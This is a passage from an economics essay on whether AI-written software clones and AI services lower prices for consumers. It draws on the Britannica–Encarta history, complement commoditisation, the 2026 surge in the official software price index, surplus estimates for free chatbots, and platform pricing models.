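Britannica's sales force made it hard for the company to respond. It had about 2,300 salespeople, who earned $500 to $600 for every printed set they sold, according to BCG, a consulting firm. The price of a CD-ROM that competed with Encarta could not cover such a commission. To prevent a revolt by the sales force, Britannica gave its own CD-ROM free to buyers of the printed set and charged everyone else $1,000. By 1996 its yearly sales had fallen to about half their peak, and its owner sold the company. The price was $135 million, according to a Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *Wikipedia Didn't Kill Brittanica*.

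Joseph Esposito, who ran Britannica during part of this period, disputes the usual story. He told Tedium (2017) that the company deliberately chose the internet over CD-ROMs, and it did launch an online version in late 1994. *The Reference Wars* (Greenstein, 2017) attributes the fall in book sales to Encarta but agrees that Britannica's managers understood what was happening. Greenstein blames conflict between the company's old and new businesses, much as he and his co-authors do for IBM.

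Microsoft did not gain the profits Britannica lost. Encarta helped sell Windows computers but made no money itself, according to the Wired article. Microsoft closed it in 2009 because it could not compete with Wikipedia, as the former newspaper publisher Gordon Crovitz explained in *Sorry, Britannica, Wikipedia's Not Only Bigger But Better*. Volunteers write Wikipedia, and a charity runs it. Brockhaus, Germany's best-known encyclopaedia, also left the market after failing to find a way to compete with its online rivals, according to IMD's *When digital David meets physical Goliath*. Most of the gain went to readers, who got a much larger encyclopaedia for free.

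### Making the neighbouring product cheap

Economists call products that people use together complements. When computers get cheaper, more people buy them, and each new computer needs an operating system. Spolsky concluded that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." The economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian had discussed the idea in a 1999 book. In *Laws of Tech*, Gwern considers that book Spolsky's likely source.

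An example shows how much such a company can gain. Suppose the keenest buyer would pay $2,000 for a computer and its operating system together, and the number of buyers falls in a straight line as the combined price rises. Clone makers sell the hardware at a price of h. A company with a monopoly on the operating system, and no marginal cost, then earns the most by charging

(2,000 − h) / 2

| | Hardware at $1,600 | Hardware at $800 |
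|---|---|---|
| Price of the operating system | $200 | $600 |
| Combined price | $1,800 | $1,400 |
| Buyers (1 = starting number) | 1 | 3 |
| Operating system profit (1 = starting profit) | 1 | 9 |

The hardware becomes $800 cheaper, but buyers save only $400 because the operating system monopolist raises its price by $400. If many companies sold equivalent operating systems at marginal cost, buyers would save the whole $800.

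The example probably exaggerates how much the operating system's price would rise. It assumes that the system's quality stays the same, but quality-adjusted prices of operating systems fell while hardware was getting cheaper. It is safer to predict that more people will buy the complement than that its price will rise.

Spolsky's explanation of why companies give things away fits much of the history. Microsoft gained from cheap PCs, and Encarta gave families a reason to buy a PC. IBM paid programmers to work on free software because it sold consulting to the companies that used it. Wikipedia is an exception, since its volunteers had no other product to sell.

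But the strategy often failed. IBM made add-ons for its PC cheap and then lost control of the PC itself. Sun, which sold servers and other computers, supported free software, hoping to sell more hardware. But it also developed Java, a programming language whose programs run on any company's computers, which made Sun's own machines easier to replace. Oracle, a database company, bought Sun in 2010.

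Windows and Office are complements, but Microsoft owned both and charged for both. It did not need to make Office cheap to sell Windows. Spolsky admits that his Netscape example is shaky. The browser company published its code, which would fit his theory, but he thinks its managers may simply have gone along with what the programmers wanted.

### Where the profit goes next

Christensen claimed more broadly that when one layer of an industry becomes a commodity, the layer next to it stops being one and starts to earn the profits. He called this the law of conservation of modularity. Every's *Finding Power* notes that its original name was the law of conservation of attractive profits.

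The argument starts with a product that is not yet good enough for its customers, as computers were in their early decades. At that time, a company that designed every part to fit the others could build a better machine than one that assembled standard parts. Christensen said IBM had 70 percent of the market and made 95 percent of the industry's profit, while its suppliers made almost none.

Once ordinary computers were good enough for most buyers, many companies could assemble them from standard parts. Compaq gained little by adding a faster processor, because Dell could buy the same one. The processor and the operating system still limited what a computer could do, so the profits moved to their makers, Intel and Microsoft.

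The claim fits PCs well, even if Bresnahan and his colleagues are right about IBM's internal troubles. It barely applies to office software, which never became a commodity. Server software fits too, but Christensen and the publisher Tim O'Reilly disagreed about how Red Hat made its money. Christensen thought it came from software that kept Linux running reliably, while O'Reilly said Red Hat's real skill was assembling the pieces of Linux into a finished system. A forecast of where profits will move is hard to prove wrong if experts can't agree on which layer of an existing product earns them.

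Encyclopaedias are a poor fit for the idea of "conservation", that profits lost in one layer reappear in another. No later encyclopaedia business replaced the one Britannica lost. Search engines may have captured some of the value, since they sell advertising beside links to free articles. But they also earn money from many searches unrelated to encyclopaedias, so it would be a stretch to treat their profits as the ones Britannica lost.

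Two forecasts in Christensen's 2004 talk are a fairer test. He expected Linux to have trouble replacing Windows on desktop computers but to spread through handheld devices. He was right. Android, which is built on Linux, became the most widely used phone operating system. He also expected phones to become assemblies of standard parts and profits to move elsewhere in the industry. Instead, Apple earned the largest share of smartphone profits with the iPhone, for which it designs both the hardware and the operating system.

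### How far the comparison with AI holds

Four conditions help to explain why these cases turned out so differently.

| Product | Open standard | Legal right to copy | Marginal cost near zero | Dominant firm in a neighbouring layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCs | yes | the design | no | Microsoft, Intel |
| Office programs | only in part | menus, but not code | yes | Microsoft |
| Server software | yes | everything, including code | yes | none at first |
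| Encyclopaedias | not needed | facts, but not text | yes, once digital | Microsoft at first |
| AI-written clones | only in part | functions, but not code | yes, unless they use AI | not settled |

AI makes an open standard less important for software than it was for PCs. Clone makers needed IBM's manual because a memory card had to fit exactly to work. With software, an AI model can convert files and rewrite old macros in the new program's commands. That would have reduced the switching costs that worried Judge Boudin, even if Lotus had won. But a converted spreadsheet may contain an error that nobody notices for months, so AI translation is a poorer substitute for a shared standard than Spolsky's hard drive example suggests.

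The legal position of AI-written clones resembles Borland's. *Lotus v. Borland* binds courts only in a few northeastern states and Puerto Rico, but the Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2021, when it ruled that Google had made fair use of about 11,500 lines of Java code it copied for Android. The Court did not decide whether copyright protected those lines, which name and organise Java's commands. Google wrote its own code to carry the commands out. Boudin had suggested a similar solution in 1995. Neither ruling gives a company a general right to copy the code that carries out the commands in a rival's program. Developers of open-weight AI models license others to copy them, while developers of closed models keep the parameters on their own servers.

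The biggest difference between AI and encyclopaedias is marginal cost. Wikipedia can run on donations because showing an article to one more reader costs almost nothing, whereas a long job for an AI agent can cost a dollar or more every time. Software that relies heavily on AI is therefore more likely to end up like PCs, which became much cheaper but never free. A photo editor that runs on the user's own computer has no such cost, so a free clone of it could spread as widely as Linux did.

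Competition in the neighbouring layer is the hardest of these conditions to judge. When PCs became cheap, buyers had little choice of operating system, so Microsoft could keep part of the saving. Software companies today can use open-weight models or rent models from several AI companies, which cut many of their prices in 2026. As long as that competition lasts, AI companies can't easily take the saving when software built on their models gets cheaper.

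The competition would weaken if customers became locked in to one company's agents, as Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur expect in *Up the Stack*. It could also weaken if a large company gave away an AI product to support another business, as Microsoft did with Encarta. Customers would pay less at first, but independent sellers of similar products might not survive. The company could later recover the cost by raising the price of whatever it still charged for.

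## Whether consumers have gained so far

Buyers of personal computers, server software and encyclopaedias ended up paying much less. But official statistics show American households paying more for software since AI tools spread. The national accounts' price index for computer software and accessories fell by an average of 5.3 percent a year for about 25 years. From November 2025 to March 2026, it rose at an annual rate of 73 percent, according to Barbarino and colleagues at the Federal Reserve. Consumers could still have gained, because some get better software for the money and others use free AI tools whose value the index doesn't measure.

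### What the official index shows

An annual rate is how much prices would rise in a year if they kept rising at the same pace. Prices actually rose about 20 percent over the four months, which compounds to 73 percent over twelve (1.20 × 1.20 × 1.20 = 1.73).

This index in the national accounts comes from the consumer price index, so the monthly consumer price releases can be used to update it. The table sets November 2025 at 100 and adds the changes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the consumer price index, has published since March.

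| Month in 2026 | Change from month before | Level (November 2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| March | | 120 |
| April | +5.0% | 126 |
| May | 0.0% | 126 |
| June | +2.3% | 129 |
| July | +0.5% | 130 |
| August | −2.2% | 127 |
| September | +0.4% | 127 |
| October | −1.5% | 125 |

Prices were 14.5 percent higher in May than a year earlier, a record at the time according to Axios' *What the rise in flash drives tells us about inflation (and AI)* (2026). The increase reached 17.4 percent in June and 21.2 percent in July. There is no such figure for October because a lapse in government funding stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting prices in October 2025, according to its *Consumer Price Index News Release* (2026).

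The fall in October may be noise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 6. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026) lists a standard error of 1.27 percentage points for this category, so a true change anywhere between a 4 percent fall and a 1 percent rise would fit the data.

November 2025 was also an unusually low starting point. In July 2026 the index was 30 percent above its November level but only 21 percent above its July 2025 level, so it had fallen by about 6 percent from July to November 2025. The same arithmetic gives a fall of about 9 percent from May to November. Part of the surge therefore reversed an earlier drop. Holiday discounts could partly explain the low November level, although Barbarino and colleagues found that a standard seasonal correction made little difference.

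The surge drew the Federal Reserve's attention because it affected overall inflation. Core consumer prices in the national accounts rose at an annual rate of 4.38 percent over the four months, and this category, which has a 1.2 percent weight in the index, contributed 0.66 percentage points of that.

### Flash drives in the software index

The software category in consumer price statistics covers programs, mobile apps and video games, but also flash drives and blank discs. The matching category in the national accounts uses the same price index, even though it excludes physical accessories. Flash memory has become much more expensive because AI data centres need huge amounts of storage. Hoenig (2026) reports in *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns*, a commentary for the brokerage Schwab, that manufacturers' prices for storage devices rose 32 percent in the year to June. AI has therefore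 raised the official price of software partly by making storage hardware scarce.

Barbarino and colleagues looked up prices in online shops to estimate how much of the surge came from accessories. The 20 best-selling flash drives cost 69 percent more than in November. Blank DVDs cost 1 percent less, blank CDs cost the same and blank Blu-ray discs cost 10 percent more. Weighted equally, the four products rose in price by an average of 19.5 percent, or 70.6 percent at an annual rate.

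The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not publish accessories' share of the index. Household spending data suggest about 11 percent. A statistical model of how the index has moved with producer prices since January 2024 suggests 30 percent, but it explains only about a third of the movements. If the share is 30 percent, accessories contributed about 21 points of the 73 percent, leaving 52 percent.

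But the 52 percent is software's contribution to the whole index, and software makes up only 70 percent of the index in this calculation. Software prices must therefore have risen at a rate of 52 / 0.70 = 74 percent. The national accounts category contains only software, so it should use the 74 percent figure. On the note's assumptions, removing accessories does not lower the inflation rate, because accessory prices rose about as fast as software prices.

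The result changes if flash drives have more weight in the index than blank discs, which few households still buy. If flash drives make up the entire 11 percent share and their 69 percent rise took place within the four months, as the note assumes, they account for 7.6 points of the 20 percent rise in the index. Software prices then rose by 14 percent, an annual rate of 48 percent. If flash drives make up 30 percent of the index, they account for the entire rise, and software prices hardly changed. The public data therefore cannot show how fast software prices rose, or whether they rose much at all.

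### Subscriptions and the missing quality adjustment

The statisticians follow the price of the same item from month to month, which is called the matched-model method. It worked reasonably well when shops sold programs in boxes. When version 5 came out with new features, version 4 had to become cheaper to keep selling, and the discount roughly matched the value of those features. By recording the discount, statisticians could account for better quality in the index without having to measure it.

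With a subscription, the supplier continuously updates a single version, so there is no old version to discount. When the program improves, the price index records no change if the price stays the same and records the whole increase as inflation if the price rises.

Heavier use of AI features causes a similar problem. If a supplier raises a subscription from $10 to $12 because its customers now make twice as many AI requests, the index shows 20 percent inflation even though the customers are getting more of the service. The Federal Reserve note describes this problem but does not estimate its size.

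Statisticians could correct for quality with a hedonic regression, as economists did for personal computers, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics makes no quality adjustment for software. Barbarino and colleagues therefore tried a substitute based on AI benchmarks, standard tests of what models can do. They compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across 117 comparisons, the newer model scored 39.4 percent higher on average.

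They then assumed that a quarter of this gain, or 9.85 percent, carried over to the quality of consumer software during the four months. At an annual rate that is 32.6 percent. Dividing the price rise by the quality gain gives

1.743 / 1.326 − 1 = 31 percent

for software, and multiplying by its 70 percent share gives the 22 percent in the note. If half of the gain carries over, the note's figure falls to 1 percent. The last column of the table shows the rate for software alone, which does not treat the missing accessories as if their prices had stayed the same. The final row extends the calculation beyond the note's scenarios.

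| Assumption | Rate in the note | Rate for software alone |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 73% | 74% |
| Accessories removed | 52% | 74% |
| A quarter of the AI gain counts as quality | 22% | 31% |
| Half of the AI gain counts | 1% | 2% |
| All of the AI gain counts | not estimated | −36% |

### Why benchmark scores are a weak measure of quality

The results depend almost entirely on how much of the benchmark gain counts as better software. The price rise disappears if slightly more than half counts, but software prices still rose at a rate of 64 percent if only a twentieth does. Barbarino and colleagues acknowledge that the full gain is probably an upper limit, but they give no evidence for choosing a quarter or a half.

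A percentage gain in a test score also doesn't reliably show how much users benefit. A model that improves from 5 to 10 percent on a hard test has doubled its score, while one that improves from 90 to 99 percent has raised its score by only 10 percent. But the second model now makes a tenth as many mistakes as before, which may matter far more to someone who relies on it.

Much of the software in the index doesn't use the newest models. A game or an antivirus program can be the same in March as in November, however much Claude or Gemini improved in between. And someone who only types letters in a word processor gains little when its AI assistant gets better at mathematics.

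A hedonic regression would avoid these problems, but nobody has estimated how much more households pay for software built on a model with higher benchmark scores. For a fair comparison, the same program would have to be sold with and without the AI, to customers who know they have a choice.

The note's most extreme scenario assumes that, without measurement errors, software prices would have kept falling at 5.3 percent a year. This gives an upper limit on the errors, but it assumes that no supplier's prices really rose. The note concludes more broadly that measurement error may explain between a quarter and well over half of the category's contribution to inflation. The lower end is doubtful because it depends on the 52 percent figure. But the note correctly warns that nobody is adjusting for quality while the products are changing quickly.

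### What software companies charged

The producer price index for application software, which tracks what publishers receive from businesses as well as households, offers a partial check. A chart in the Federal Reserve note shows the index's four-month changes at annual rates since 2016. *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation, Accessible Data* (2026), which describes the note's charts in words, gives the scale as −15 to 30 percent, so publishers' prices never rose at close to 74 percent a year in that period. This makes it more likely that flash drives, or a few popular consumer products, caused much of the surge.

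Producer price indexes for software rose in early 2026, but the increases showed signs of slowing by April. Barbarino and colleagues note that prices followed a similar pattern in 2023 and 2024, so part of the rise may have been seasonal. They also found some evidence of higher costs. Since the pandemic, producer prices for data processing and hosting have risen by an average of 1.9 percent a year, about one percentage point faster than before.

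Software renewal prices for businesses are harder to find because large customers negotiate privately. Many published averages come from companies that sell help with those negotiations and benefit if renewals look expensive. List prices are more reliable, though big customers often pay less. The table gives some well-known increases in dollars per user per month.

| Product | Old price | New price | Increase | From |
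|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace Business Standard | 12.00 | 14.00 | 17% | early 2025 |
| Adobe Creative Cloud, all apps, for individuals | 59.99 | 69.99 | 17% | June 2025 |
| Microsoft 365 Business Standard | 12.50 | 14.00 | 12% | July 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 E3, for large companies | 36.00 | 39.00 | 8% | July 2026 |

Google raised the plan's price by 17 percent, from $12 to $14 per user per month, when it added its Gemini AI assistant. Businesses that did not want Gemini paid more, but those already buying it separately for another $20 a month saw their total bill fall from $32 to $14 per user.

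### Microsoft's Copilot bundle

In January 2025 Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to its household plans in the United States, Microsoft 365 Personal and Family. It raised the price of the Personal plan from $69.99 to $99.99 a year, an increase of 43 percent, and the Family plan from $99.99 to $129.99. Without a quality adjustment, a price index that included the Personal plan would have recorded the full 43 percent as inflation.

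The change had reached Australia in October 2024, where the Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159 a year and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. A year later the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which enforces consumer law, sued Microsoft, alleging that the company had misled about 2.7 million customers by telling them they had to either accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but according to the regulator, customers found out about it only if they began to cancel.

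In November 2025 Microsoft apologised to Australian subscribers and offered partial refunds to those who moved to the Classic plan. It is up to the Federal Court of Australia to decide whether Microsoft broke the law.

The two plans were the same software with and without AI, so they come close to the fair comparison that the benchmark method lacks. A customer who knew about both and paid the extra A$50 must have valued Copilot at A$50 a year or more. But if the regulator is right, many customers paid the extra only because they did not know about the cheaper plan. The number of people who pay for a bundle is therefore a poor measure of what its AI features are worth to them.

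Lock-in made it easier for Microsoft to raise the price. To avoid the increase, Word and Excel users who had never asked for Copilot would have had to move their files and learn a new program, and for many households saving $30 a year isn't worth that trouble. Customers who found the Classic plan could avoid the increase by refusing the AI, without giving up the software.

### Measuring what free AI is worth

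Most people who use AI chatbots pay nothing for them. A free service has a price of zero in a price index, however useful it is. Economists can estimate its value by asking people in a choice experiment whether they would give it up for a month in return for a payment.

In a common version, researchers offer each person only one amount to give up the service, such as $10 for some people, $50 for others and $200 for the rest. The share who accept each amount indicates how the service's value varies across users. The median value is the amount that half of users would accept. Because the service is free, the payment a user would need to give it up is also an estimate of that user's consumer surplus.

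People can easily exaggerate how much they value a service when nothing is at stake. To discourage this, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers told participants in the Facebook part of *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019) that they would pick about one in 200 at random and hold those people to their choices. The median user wanted $48 to leave Facebook for a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017.

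Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the approach to generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025) and found that users wanted an average of $98 to give it up for a month. At that rate, its value to an estimated 82 million adult users in the United States was about $97 billion for 2024. The leading AI companies earned about $7 billion in revenue from generative AI in the United States that year. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the annual value at $172 billion by early 2026 and found that the median value per user had tripled in a year.

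The average household spends about $31 a year on software and apps, while a user who would have to be paid $98 a month to give up AI values it at $1,176 a year. Even if the experiments overstate that value several times over, it would be much larger than anything households could save on the software they buy.

Averages can hide large differences between users. Suppose five people would give up AI for $5, $20, $40, $100 and $325 a month. The average is $98, but the person in the middle needs only $40, and the heaviest user accounts for two thirds of the total. A national figure can therefore be large even if most people's gains are modest.

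People also tend to demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Someone who wants $98 to give up a chatbot for a month might refuse to pay $40 for a month of access. A month is too short to find other ways of working, so the payment people want may overstate what they would lose each month if the service disappeared for good.

Other people's use can also inflate the figure. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for a month while everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. AI is less social than TikTok, but a student may want a chatbot mainly because other students have one. The payment this student would demand to give it up then partly measures how much falling behind would hurt, and that payment could rise as everyone uses chatbots more, without anyone being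 better off.

The estimates cover generative AI as a whole. A user who lost access to only one chatbot would lose much less, because several others can do the same tasks. This competition helps explain why users keep so much of the value. It also means that the $97 billion can't be used to estimate what any one company could charge.

### Lower prices, better products and free substitutes

These estimates measure the value of a new kind of product, not whether existing software became cheaper. Reports that "AI is making software cheaper" often mix up the same product costing less, a better product costing the same, and a free product replacing a paid one. Each can help consumers, but they affect a price index very differently.

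Take a photo editor that costs $20 a month and is worth $30 to its user, who has a surplus of $10.

| What changes | Price paid | Worth to the user | Surplus | Recorded price change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same editor becomes cheaper | $15 | $30 | $15 | −25% |
| A better editor costs the same | $20 | $35 | $15 | 0% |
| A much better editor costs more | $25 | $40 | $15 | +25% |
| The user moves to a weaker, free editor | $0 | $15 | $15 | 0% |
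| The editor adds a feature the user doesn't want and costs more | $25 | $30 | $5 | +25% |

The user gains $5 in each of the first four cases, but the index can show a fall, no change or a rise. In the last case the user loses $5, and the index shows the same 25 percent rise as in the third. The free editor doesn't show up as a price cut because the index follows the price of the old editor, which hasn't changed. The official statistics would show only that the household spent less on software.

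The price of using an AI model of a given ability has fallen enormously, but the customers who pay it directly are mostly developers and businesses. The prices households pay for ordinary software have shown no comparable fall. The well-known subscriptions became more expensive in 2025 and 2026, and the official price index rose.

Writing assistants and image tools can do things in 2026 that no household software could do at any price a few years earlier. Their value to the average subscriber is still unknown, because so many companies bundle them with other products in a way that customers cannot easily refuse.

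The largest measured gain comes from free products. People use free chatbots in place of software they used to buy, such as grammar checkers and translation programs, and for jobs they used to do themselves or not at all. The surplus estimates count both uses together, so they don't measure how much paid software AI has replaced. AI has also helped developers make free copies of paid programs, but use of new software has grown only weakly, which suggests that few households rely on these copies yet.

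### How much innovators keep

In the long run, companies that invent something have usually kept very little of its value. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus used data on productivity, prices and profits from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that innovators kept about 7 percent of the gain at first, and that competition then reduced their extra profit by about 20 percent a year. Over the whole life of an innovation, they kept about 2.2 percent, and most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

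An example shows how a first-year share of 7 percent becomes 2.2 percent overall. Suppose an invention saves $100 a year forever, and the inventor keeps $7 of that in the first year and 20 percent less each year after that. Discounted at 9 percent a year (divided by 1.09 for each year of delay), the inventor's profits are worth about $26 today and the savings about $1,211, so the inventor's share is about 2.2 percent.

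Generative AI companies' $7 billion of revenue in 2024 was about 7 percent of the $104 billion total of users' surplus and company revenue. This share resembles the one Nordhaus found only by coincidence, because he measured profits, and the AI companies were spending heavily to attract users. A company that sells below cost also has a reason to raise its prices later.

Nordhaus's figure is an average for the American business economy, most of which sold products that rivals could copy and customers could easily replace. An established software company with locked-in customers may keep more of a cost saving, and for longer. If it initially kept half of the saving, as a monopolist facing linear demand would, and competition reduced that extra profit by only 5 percent a year, the company would keep 32 percent of the gain by the same calculation, instead of 2.2 percent.

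Nordhaus also counted only what innovators kept. Suppliers of a scarce input can also profit from an innovation they had no part in. Demand from AI data centres let the makers of flash memory raise their prices, and households paid part of the increase whenever they bought a flash drive. Hoenig reports that the price increases have spread to larger purchases. In June 2026 Apple raised the prices of its MacBooks and iPads by 17 to 25 percent, blaming the demand for memory and storage.

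## What is left of a platform when AI replaces one side

The people who serve a platform's buyers protect it even from rivals with equally good software. AI weakens that protection when it can do their work, such as answering questions, drawing pictures or driving cars. Whether buyers then pay less depends largely on who controls the AI.

### Getting both sides to join

Two French economists set out the standard theory in a 2003 article, which later reappeared in a competition law journal as Rochet and Tirole's *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2014). Their basic model suits a payment card network. Shoppers want a card that many shops accept, and shops want to accept a card that many shoppers carry. If the network charges b to the buyer and s to the seller for each transaction, and a transaction costs it c, its profit is

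(b + s − c) × B × S

Suppose B = 10 − b thousand buyers are willing to pay b dollars per transaction, and S = 6 − s thousand sellers are willing to pay s dollars. Each buyer makes one transaction with each seller, and each transaction costs the network $1. The network then earns the most by charging buyers $5 and sellers $1, which produces 5,000 × 5,000 = 25 million transactions. Charging each side $3 would bring in the same $6 per transaction but produce only 7,000 × 3,000 = 21 million transactions.

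Rochet and Tirole define a two-sided market as one where the number of transactions depends on how the platform splits its total price between the sides. The split would not matter if sellers could add their fee to each buyer's bill.

Platforms often lose money on one side and profit from the other. Makers of game consoles sell the machine cheaply and collect royalties from game developers, while Microsoft earns its money from Windows users and spends heavily on helping developers. *An Instant Classic* (Schmalensee, 2014) gives the example of a shopping mall that offers free parking and charges the shops. A low price on one side is therefore weak evidence of how much power a platform has.

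The other standard model, Armstrong's *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2005), published in a journal in 2006, covers platforms that charge people for joining. Belleflamme and Peitz (2016), in *Platforms and network effects*, work through the case of two platforms whose users each join only one. Each group pays

cost of serving a member + differentiation − benefit the group brings to the other side

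Differentiation is the gap in fees that would make a platform's most loyal member switch to a rival. Suppose each member costs the platform $3 to serve, and differentiation is $6 on both sides. If buyers bring sellers a benefit of $8 and sellers bring buyers a benefit of $2, buyers pay $1 and sellers pay $7. The platform accepts a $2 loss on each buyer because buyers attract sellers.

Under this formula, if AI does the sellers' work and sellers no longer gain from reaching buyers, platforms have no reason to subsidise buyers, and the buyers' fee rises from $1 to $9. The two platforms also earn more because they compete less for members. Buyers gain only if the change lets new rivals in, which the formula does not include.

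### What a larger network is worth

Suppose a platform with 1,000 suppliers is worth $9 a month to a buyer, and a rival with 100 suppliers is worth $5. The larger platform can charge $4 more. If anyone can buy AI supply worth $8, the rival can offer that instead of its suppliers' work, and the larger platform can charge only $1 more.

| AI supply is worth | Rival is worth | Premium of the larger platform |
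|---|---|---|
| no AI | $5 | $4 |
| $6 | $6 | $3 |
| $8 | $8 | $1 |
| $9 | $9 | $0 |

AI worth less than $5 doesn't change the premium, because the rival's own suppliers are better. Between $5 and $9, each additional dollar of AI value lowers the premium by a dollar.

AI supply also makes it easier to start a platform. When the rival charges nothing and the larger platform charges $4, a buyer gains $5 from joining either. A newcomer without suppliers would have to pay each buyer more than $5 to join, then hope to recover the money from suppliers who come later. Belleflamme and Peitz call this strategy "divide-and-conquer". With AI supply worth $8 to each buyer, the newcomer can charge almost $3 from the start and still offer buyers a better deal.

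The example treats AI as a substitute for suppliers. If AI instead helps suppliers and adds $3 to the value of each platform, the platforms are worth $12 and $8, and the premium is still $4.

Buyers also differ in how much they value AI supply. It might be worth $9 to nine in ten of them and nothing to the rest, who need a human specialist. Those who need a specialist would still pay a $4 premium, so the platform might keep its old price and accept losing most of its customers. Observers then couldn't tell from the listed price how much of its advantage the platform had lost.

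### Four ways to control the AI

In the next example, the AI has improved until its supply is worth $12 a month to a buyer. It costs $1 a month per buyer to run, and there are no other per-buyer costs. Each row of the table gives the highest price a buyer would pay, given their best alternative.

| Who controls the AI | What happens to the larger platform's advantage | Buyer pays | Buyer's gain |
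|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | stays with the platform | $4 | $5 |
| Everyone | vanishes | $1 | $11 |
| The larger platform | stays, as an ordinary producer's better product | $7 | $5 |
| One AI company | passes to the AI company | $3 | $9 |
| The user | vanishes | $1, in running costs | $11 |

If everyone can sell the same AI supply, competition pushes its price down to cost. PYMNTS's *AI May Redefine What Makes Platforms Competitive* reports a similar argument by Wharton professor Pinar Yildirim. She says that because AI can write posts, answer questions and summarise reviews, each extra user contributes less, and a large user base no longer reliably indicates market power. But *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) warns that lower barriers to entry may flood a platform with supply and dilute its quality. A platform could then still charge for sorting the good supply from the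 bad.

If only the larger platform has the AI, the buyer's alternative is still the $5 rival, so the price rises to $7 and the buyer gains nothing from the improvement. The company has become a producer that owns the best AI.

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models this case in more detail, with the image marketplaces Shutterstock and Adobe Stock as examples. In the model, a platform sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, alongside images from an AI trained on both creators' work. Each creator's images suit some buyers better than others, while the AI can match any buyer's taste.

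The paper's formulas show what happens to prices in an example where a perfectly matched image is worth $8 from the better creator, $6 from the weaker one and $7 from the AI. A creator's image is worth $10 less to a buyer with the opposite taste. The weaker creator leaves if their sales fall below 80 cents per buyer in the market.

| | Before AI | AI, no pay for training data | AI, with pay for training data |
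|---|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' images | $3.50 | $4.00 | $7.50 |
| Price of AI images | | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| Share buying from the weaker creator | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| Share buying from the better creator | 45% | 40% | 5% |
| Share buying AI images | | 40% | 95% |
| Average gain per buyer | $1.33 | $1.00 | $0.01 |

The platform charges $7 for an AI image worth $7, so people who buy one gain nothing. It also raises the price of creators' images, because many buyers put off by the higher price will buy from its AI instead. If it doesn't pay for training data, it must leave the weaker creator enough sales to stay, or lose that creator's images for training. Once it shares the AI revenue, creators stay to supply data even when nobody buys their images. Both creators earn more this way, but buyers lose almost everything they used to gain.

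When the underlying AI improves, the platform raises the AI price by the full amount of the improvement. AI from outside the platform limits this price. If a free general-purpose model gave each buyer $3 of value, the platform could charge at most $4 for images worth $7 to them. Luo and colleagues assume that the platform's AI can't earn anything without creators' data, an assumption that becomes less plausible as general models improve. In a model of a platform that buys content from both AI and people, *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (2025) also finds that demand for human work falls but the platform still needs some of it.

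**A few AI companies.** *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) describes a market in which AI companies develop models, platforms choose which ones to offer, and users choose platforms. If a single company owns the only good model, a platform without suppliers of its own has little to bargain with. In the example, the AI company can charge $3, because the larger platform could cut its fee to zero and leave buyers with the $9 that its human suppliers are worth. If those suppliers find other work, buyers can still turn to the rival's 100 suppliers, worth $5, so the AI company could charge up to $7. It could charge up to $12 only if the rival's suppliers left too. With several AI companies and good open-weight models, the price should stay closer to $1. The price cuts of 2026 suggest that AI companies face such competition, at least for the less advanced models.

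Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer pays for the hardware and electricity but owes no one a fee. A rented assistant gives its user less control, even if it works only for them. *The Memory Wars* (2025) asks who keeps an assistant's memory of its user when the user switches to another. If the supplier keeps it, the user is more like a customer of one AI company.

### When buyers make the product themselves

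Even when everyone has the same AI, one person can make something once and sell it to many. *Flattening Supply Chains* (Ali, Immorlica and colleagues, 2025) examines how long this advantage protects an intermediary. The model's intermediary is a single creator, such as an illustrator, rather than a two-sided platform. The creator sells to identical consumers, who each pay a fixed fee, and chooses only the quality of the work. Consumers can use the same technology to make their own version, and its suppliers compete, which keeps the technology's price at cost.

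To keep its customers, the creator must offer a quality worth at least the fee plus what a consumer would gain by making the product alone. The creator survives if

cost of making that quality ≤ fee × number of consumers

Suppose the fee is $1 and there are 100 consumers. Something of quality q is worth q dollars to each consumer and costs k × q² dollars to make, where better technology lowers k. A consumer working alone would choose a quality of 1/(2k) and gain 1/(4k) dollars.

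| k | Consumer's gain from making it alone | Quality the creator must offer | Creator's cost | Creator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | less than $0.01 | $1.00 | $200.50 | leaves |
| 10 | $0.03 | $1.03 | $10.51 | $89.49 |
| 0.25 | $1 | $2 | $1.00 | $99.00 |
| 0.01 | $25 | $26 | $6.76 | $93.24 |
| 0.001 | $250 | $251 | $63.00 | $37.00 |
| 0.0005 | $500 | $501 | $125.50 | leaves |

The creator survives when k is between about 0.0006 and 99.5. Above that range, the fees don't cover the cost of producing work worth paying for. Below it, consumers do so well on their own that the creator can't afford to match them. As better technology lowers k, the creator's profit first rises and then disappears. A larger audience widens the range at both ends.

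Consumers gain exactly as much as they would if the creator did not exist. The creator keeps all the benefit of making something once for 100 people, even though it cannot set the fee. Cheaper technology still helps consumers, because it improves the alternative the creator has to match.

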